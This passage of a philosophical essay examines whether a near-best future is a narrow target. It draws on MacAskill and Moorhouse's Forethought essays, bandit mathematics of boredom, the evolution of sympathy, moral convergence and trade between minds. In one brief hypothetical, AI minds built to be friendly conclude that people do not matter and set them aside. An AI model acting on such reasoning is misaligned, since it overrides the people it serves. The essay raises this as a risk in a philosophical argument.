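A view that counts goods and bads jointly subtracts the bads from the goods before it applies the curve. One bad unit in 10²² then makes no noticeable difference, so this view is easygoing, but it has other problems. If many galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happy ones, adding a common-sense utopia around one star would, on this view, lift the whole from the level of extinction to mostly great. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view also tends to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh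 a large chance of an excellent one. Any view based only on humanity's contribution can also rank one option above another even if the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

These are real difficulties, but the fussy views seem to have equally serious ones. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If strange consequences make easygoing views unlikely, they should make fussy views unlikely too. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse's survey gives only moderate support to their conclusion.

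The survey may also leave out some easygoing views. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, found separate counting implausible and suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. He agreed that it avoids the tipping problem, but thought it would probably still make near-term extinction look attractive.

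Someone unsure which view is right might average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person with equal confidence in three views, which give common-sense utopia values of 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which they find implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have reduced the weight of the unbounded view in everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods they prefer give unbounded views more influence, which makes a mostly-great future a narrow target again.

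### What the toy model assumes

The five factors in the toy model are independent, but real ones might not be. A society thoughtful enough to treat digital minds well may also protect love. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse accepts the general point, and has noted that more correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average.

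The range of each factor matters even more. If every factor fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59 and roughly 95% of futures would be mostly great. The model also cannot represent futures worse than extinction, and allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. The model explains how a narrow target could arise, but it is not evidence that the real target is narrow.

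In August 2025, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if a great many factors multiply, fixing one achieves little because most of the others will still be wrong. With 100 factors, the average value is about 10⁻³⁰, and perfecting one factor only doubles it. Shulman thinks there is much more to gain in worlds where people would get most things right unless something disrupted them, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims. MacAskill accepted the objection for 100 factors but not necessarily for five, and added that people might improve several factors together. In the example where only love scores badly, fixing that one factor raises the future's value from a tenth of the best feasible level to more than nine-tenths.

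The number of factors in the toy model also affects how much of the expected value comes from the best 0.01% of futures, which score above 1 on the scale. With five factors, these futures contribute about 0.2%, so the cut-off at 1 does little harm. With 100, they contribute more than 99%, and "best feasible" becomes a misleading name for the futures just below them.

Measuring every future against the best feasible one can also make a wonderful future look worthless. On a linear view, the discovery of more galaxies greatly reduced the share of possible value that a happy Earth could achieve, but it made nobody's life worse. Moorhouse acknowledged this problem in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question him about the essays. He said that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value may sound empty,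 but its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. Its low score would mean only that another future could have been much better.

In the same discussion, a reader asked why people should pursue a target they will probably miss when they could steadily improve the society they have. These two aims can conflict, as the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal. Moorhouse hopes that mostly the same actions serve both aims, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

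People can also succeed in part. MacAskill and Assadi expect different groups to divide up the resources of space. If a tenth of those resources went to the best possible use, then on a linear view the future would be at least a tenth as good as it could be, even if the rest were wasted. Love might disappear from one region and flourish in another, and the loss would not make the second region less valuable unless the value of each region depended on the others.

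MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how rare mostly-great futures are in a world where few people try to bring about the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be. Future minds might try much harder. *The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026), by a supporter who now works for Forethought, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten, because people might take moral advice from superintelligent AI but may well ignore it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, examines whether future minds would agree on what to aim at.

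## Whether different minds would arrive at the same values

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), their sequel to *No Easy Eutopia* for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse use two examples to show that a narrow target is easy to hit if something steers towards it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Wings also evolved more than once, although no animal was trying to grow them. If very different minds all came to value love, play and curiosity, it would matter much less whether future minds began with human psychology. Minds could converge on such values because they are useful to almost any mind, or because clear thinking leads to them. Minds that never agreed could still strike bargains that left room for love.

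### Boredom as a test case

Nearly every agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. If boredom is only what makes animals search for better methods, other capable minds should have something like it.

Yudkowsky disagrees. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. Humans don't tire of breathing or thinking, he observes, but they do tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if its pixels change shade each time. They want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new. Evolution presumably gave them this taste because it made them explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake. An agent that wanted only paperclips would search hard for better ways to make them, search less as discoveries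 became rarer, and then repeat the best method indefinitely. Evolved aliens might have a different kind of boredom. If theirs were stricter than ours, they might look at one day of one human life and see no reason to look at more.

A standard problem in statistics shows how quickly an efficient learner can lose interest. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Each machine's payouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one machine pays 0.5 more on average, but the agent doesn't know which. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) describes a classic result by Lai and Robbins. Over a long run of *T* choices, a good strategy has to try the worse machine at least about (2*σ*²/*Δ*²) × ln *T* times, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *Δ* is the gap between the averages. Here that is 8 × ln *T*, or about 110 tries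 in a million choices.

The result is exact only as the number of choices approaches infinity, so 110 is a guide, not a strict minimum. Still, the formula implies that the agent never stops exploring but does so less and less often, about once in 125 choices after a thousand choices and about once in 125,000 after a million. An agent that only wants to be fairly sure of finding a nearly best machine can stop exploring after a finite number of tries.

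The answer is different if the payouts change over time. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) proves that when payouts can drift, even the best strategy falls short of perfect play by an amount of order *T*^(2/3). For a million choices, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and ln *T* is about 14, although the constants in front of them also matter. Old results become outdated, so the agent has reason to discard them and try the options again. For payouts that change abruptly, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) finds that a strategy that counts only the most recent results does almost as well as any strategy can.

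The dispute is partly about whether a very powerful mind would still face a changing world. Some of Yudkowsky's critics think it would, because useful mathematical problems never run out and a mind cannot know in advance what it will need when it meets a rival. They suspect the life of a paperclip maximiser would fill more interesting books than humanity has written. Others point to games that computers have solved. Perfect play in a chess endgame contains little of the strategy that people enjoy analysing, and players of middling skill use a wider range of strategies than perfect ones. A mind that had finished developing its technology and had no rivals would be in the perfect player's position. Competition may therefore keep a very powerful mind inquisitive, although it also threatens love.

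### Whether useful curiosity is love of novelty

A mind could keep exploring forever without valuing novelty. In the experiments of *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), AI agents trained only to collect reward still sought information, provided their environment had recurring patterns and they could remember what had happened. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes another way to get exploration without a novelty bonus, by training agents on an objective that accounts for the chance to try again. These agents have no reason to explore once they are certain which action is best.

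An agent that does value novelty may still explore badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, an agent must permanently choose either inspection or play. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. In play, the display responds to each button press with random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it learns nothing by watching. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises a reward for surprising observations will always choose play. So will one that maximises a reward for rarely seen observations, if the scoring covers at least 64 steps.

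Yudkowsky's kind of boredom would avoid this trap, since the display is much like his example of a video game with recoloured pixels. He describes something closer to a reward for information gained. Viteri and colleagues show that such a reward favours every real improvement in exploration, at least when there are finitely many possibilities and the agent values later learning as much as earlier learning.

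However, even a good reward for learning can pull an agent away from the best way of doing its job if the reward is permanent, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Designers can shrink the reward over time, and an engineer who wanted only competence would therefore have reason to let curiosity fade. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for a similar reason, because they have less time left to use what they discover.

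One early reader of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that humans are so different. He said that plenty of people happily succeed in the same way year after year, and want a new car or partner mainly for the status. That is surely true of some people, but it doesn't explain those who do crosswords alone and tell nobody.

Different minds would therefore still investigate a good deal because knowledge is useful, but they probably wouldn't stay curious once the answers stopped being useful. Forethought's essay compares someone who wants to own as many books as possible with someone who only wants to be well read. The collector will end up with far more books. Similarly, minds that want knowledge only for what they can do with it may learn much less than a curious civilisation would, and the mathematics gives no reason to think they would enjoy learning any of it.

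### Sympathy and attachment in other species

Cooperation has evolved many times. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, who may later return the favour, and worker ants labour all their lives for a colony of relatives. Evolution can favour helping when the helper shares genes with those it helps, or when they are likely to help in return. Minds of any design that met repeatedly and could punish cheats would often have reason to cooperate. But attachment is only one way to produce cooperation, and few people think worker ants feel attached to each other.

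Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds*, also from 2009, explains why humans might have taken the affectionate route. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by making one's own brain imitate theirs, and "sympathy" to mean smiling when they smile and hurting when they hurt. Sympathy may have begun with love for children and siblings and then spread to allies, since an animal that winces when its friends wince will avoid making them angry. Human brains already imitated others in order to predict them, so sympathy required only a small further change.

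An AI system would not need to take that step. It could model a person in a separate process, much as it would model a machine, without sharing the person's feelings. It might still smile at people to keep them cooperative. Yudkowsky accepts that a fair share of evolved alien species may have sympathy. Those without it might trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisal, but they would not be friends with us or with one another.

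Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that sympathy arises much more easily. A brain has only a few basic rewards, such as food and relief from pain, but it must estimate how rewarding countless unfamiliar situations will be, which it does by learning from similar ones. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" share the concept of pain, so some of the badness of the first carries over to the second. To prevent this completely, a brain would have to keep separate versions of every concept for itself and for everybody else, which would be wasteful. If Millidge is right, any mind that learns this way, including some AI systems, should have some sympathy by default, and evolution has often had to suppress sympathy towards rivals.

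The reply *Against empathy-by-default* argues that lasting sympathy would need a specific evolved mechanism. Without one, a brain that learns from experience might treat other people's experiences as its own for a few minutes in infancy, but it would soon discover that their meals do not fill its stomach and their bruises do not hurt. Similarly, a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because they look alike, but will stop relying on the resemblance after one bite. The evolved mechanism would have to prevent the brain from making this kind of correction.

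This reply seems right about lasting sympathy, which can lead people to endure torture for someone else. One reader suggested that a child who depends on others might simply learn that their well-being is good for her. But adults drop many other childhood habits once their circumstances change, yet most keep caring about their parents after they begin to earn a living.

Other animals provide some evidence. Millidge cites rats that will not pull a lever for food if the lever also gives another rat a painful shock. Elephants and dolphins nurse sick companions, even unrelated ones, and apes comfort the loser of a fight. Crows and their relatives reportedly behave in similar ways, though some of the evidence on the animals cleverer than rats is anecdotal. Such behaviour fits both explanations, because selection could have built a special mechanism wherever animals lived closely together.

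Birds are the most interesting case because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. About nine in ten bird species raise their young in pairs, compared with fewer than one in twenty mammal species. Attachment to a mate has probably evolved many times, often where the young need two parents. But it evolved from similar parts in birds and mammals, because both inherited closely related versions of oxytocin and vasopressin. The experiment that gave meadow voles a prairie vole's receptors suggests that a small change to such parts can be enough to produce attachment. These findings make attachment likely among descendants of the same ancient animals, but they are much weaker evidence about minds that inherited none of those parts.

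Frank's commitment model gives a more general reason to expect attachment, since it applies to any minds that need lasting partners and cannot bind one another by contract. Uploads or AI systems that reproduce by copying and can enforce contracts perfectly would have neither that reason nor helpless young. Usefulness also gives little reason to expect attachment like that of the woman who adopted an unrelated boy. Her attachment does not depend on whether he is her kin, whereas one designed purely for usefulness probably would.

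### Whether humans would agree on reflection

Minds that did not need the same values might still reach them by thinking. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether even humans could count on reaching the same values as one another. He starts from Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting AI systems. Reality corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but it does not correct values in the same way. A mind with messy, conflicting drives can make them consistent in many ways, and strong optimisation then magnifies the differences between the results. Carlsmith points out that human drives are messy and conflicting too, so the same argument gives humans reason to distrust one another's values, unless something makes human reflection converge.

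Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of one perfect experience repeated forever, or with life in experience machines. Yudkowsky lists both among the futures that have lost almost everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But classical utilitarians would ideally fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but beyond that the trains go to opposite ends of the map.

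Love makes the disagreement worse because many people want good things mainly for themselves and those close to them. Two parents who love their children in exactly the same way may want incompatible things, each for their own child.

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only her present self, because even reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. By that standard, the woman who was about to adopt should have dreaded becoming the mother she became. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks it follows from Yudkowsky's premises if they are left unqualified, and that a great many humans would create futures much better than one full of paperclips. He later guesses that he might well like other people's ideal futures, but he bases this on imagining them hazily. The guess is reasonable, but it isn't an argument that reflection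 leads people to similar values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful in Forethought's essay. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and must decide how to use them. People's views may also seem close only because they have reflected so little, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still near each other after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no human has ever had.

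The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection doesn't lead different minds toward the same values. If it did, their values would become more similar the longer they reflected, like walkers descending into a single valley. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether it does.

### The realist's case for agreement

If moral realists are right that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, minds with very different origins might agree about cruelty for the same reason they would agree about prime numbers. Much present moral disagreement comes from confusion about facts. Two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Derek Parfit hoped that people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of bias would come to hold similar moral beliefs. Philosophers may also disagree only because philosophy is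 hard for human brains. Bostrom has suggested that even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it, and minds that found it easy might settle questions that humans never could.

Agreement of this kind would help realists answer Street's dilemma. If minds with quite different histories independently reached the same values, luck would be a poor explanation. But this agreement would not prove realism, since the minds might all have faced the same practical need to cooperate.

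Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* traces the disagreement to Hume and Kant. Followers of Hume think that learning about the world can show you how to satisfy your desires but gives you no reason to change the basic ones. Followers of Kant, as the essay presents them, think that knowledge should change desires and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. One reader objected that Kant's principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The essay also describes a route to convergence that starts from a point Hume's followers accept, which is that every rational agent wants knowledge because it helps with any goal. A superintelligence that tried to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this might transform what it wanted.

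This is possible, but an agent that wants knowledge as a means to its goal has no obvious reason to drop that goal once it has the knowledge. Even if different minds came to share values, those values might not favour humans. An author published by Oxford University Press warns that minds built to be friendly to people might work out that people do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside. A realist who trusts reflection has to accept that risk or admit to trusting reflection only when it leads to values that favour humans.

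People might also learn the moral truth and not be moved by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if moral realism is true, the correct view will strike most people as strange. Some philosophers think a person who believes an act is wrong is always at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, as some already avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In that case, everyone might agree on what is good and carry on as before.

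Many people hope for an intermediate outcome, in which humans agree with one another on reflection but aliens and AI systems do not. Forethought's essay treats this as the least likely case. Its argument is that if only an extremely narrow range of values would produce a mostly-great future, shared human nature is too vague to lead people to the same values, and anything in the world strong enough to do so would probably lead other minds to them too. This is a good argument, but it depends on how narrow the range is. If a universe of people who loved one another would be at least half as good as the best possible one, humans could reach a mostly-great future while disagreeing about a lot.

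Reflection may weaken love for particular people more than it weakens kindness. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after endless ethical thought, she could no longer justify favouring her partner over anyone else. They doubt that most people would follow that wiser self's advice. Minds that did converge on impartial concern might look after every feverish child extremely well without having a favourite, so the adopted boy would get excellent care but would no longer be irreplaceable to anyone.

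### Trade between minds that disagree

Humans have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose their own on everyone. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem of AI is at least as much about the balance of power as about values. One of his readers added that ordinary population growth also adds people who do not share our values, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with a tenth of the people, because others make things we want and they want things we can give them.

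If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most promising way to reach one is for people who hold the right moral view and act on it to trade with everyone else. These people could be a small minority, perhaps as few as one in a million. A rich collector who badly wants coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a small part of the world's wealth, because the other owners care less about them. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want the largest possible amount of happiness. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent agents could find such deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

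Some groups could even share the same resources. If one wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they can create beings who have both. But trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of something specific. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since a temple devoted only to one god can't serve the other. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people who would always want more resources as among people in general. By that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist, 99% of that group would still want something else, such as more galaxies than a rival.

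The harm from threats could outweigh the gains from trade, even if agents carry out only a few of them. Suppose that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her, and whether or not he pays, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. If 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats, and a unit spent on harm does a hundred times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the total is slightly worse than nothing. Threats that succeed also do harm, because they transfer resources from people who care about others to people willing to exploit that concern.

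Forethought's essay describes other obstacles. If a few people hold all the power, there may be no one to bargain for the right view. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. The arguments for agreement and trade led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer study he lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

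Love should be fairly easy to secure through trade. People who want it to continue somewhere would need only a tiny share of the galaxies, and agents who want far more could give up that share at almost no loss. People who want love everywhere would have to look for ways to combine it with what others want. For example, they might pay the makers of working minds to make those minds fond of one another. The makers would lose little if fond minds worked nearly as well. The buyers would also need a way to check that the affection was real.

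Trade can protect love only while someone who wants love has something to offer. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that people will probably fare badly if agents indifferent to them hold nearly all the power. Trade would also fail to protect love if people had edited away their attachments before the bargaining began, because nobody would ask for it.

People who love someone are especially vulnerable to threats, because it is easy to hurt one person and no payment can replace him. A blackmailer who held the adopted boy could get almost anything from his mother. If no law or contract could prevent such threats, attachment would become a serious weakness, and people who could edit their emotions would have one more reason to remove their attachments.
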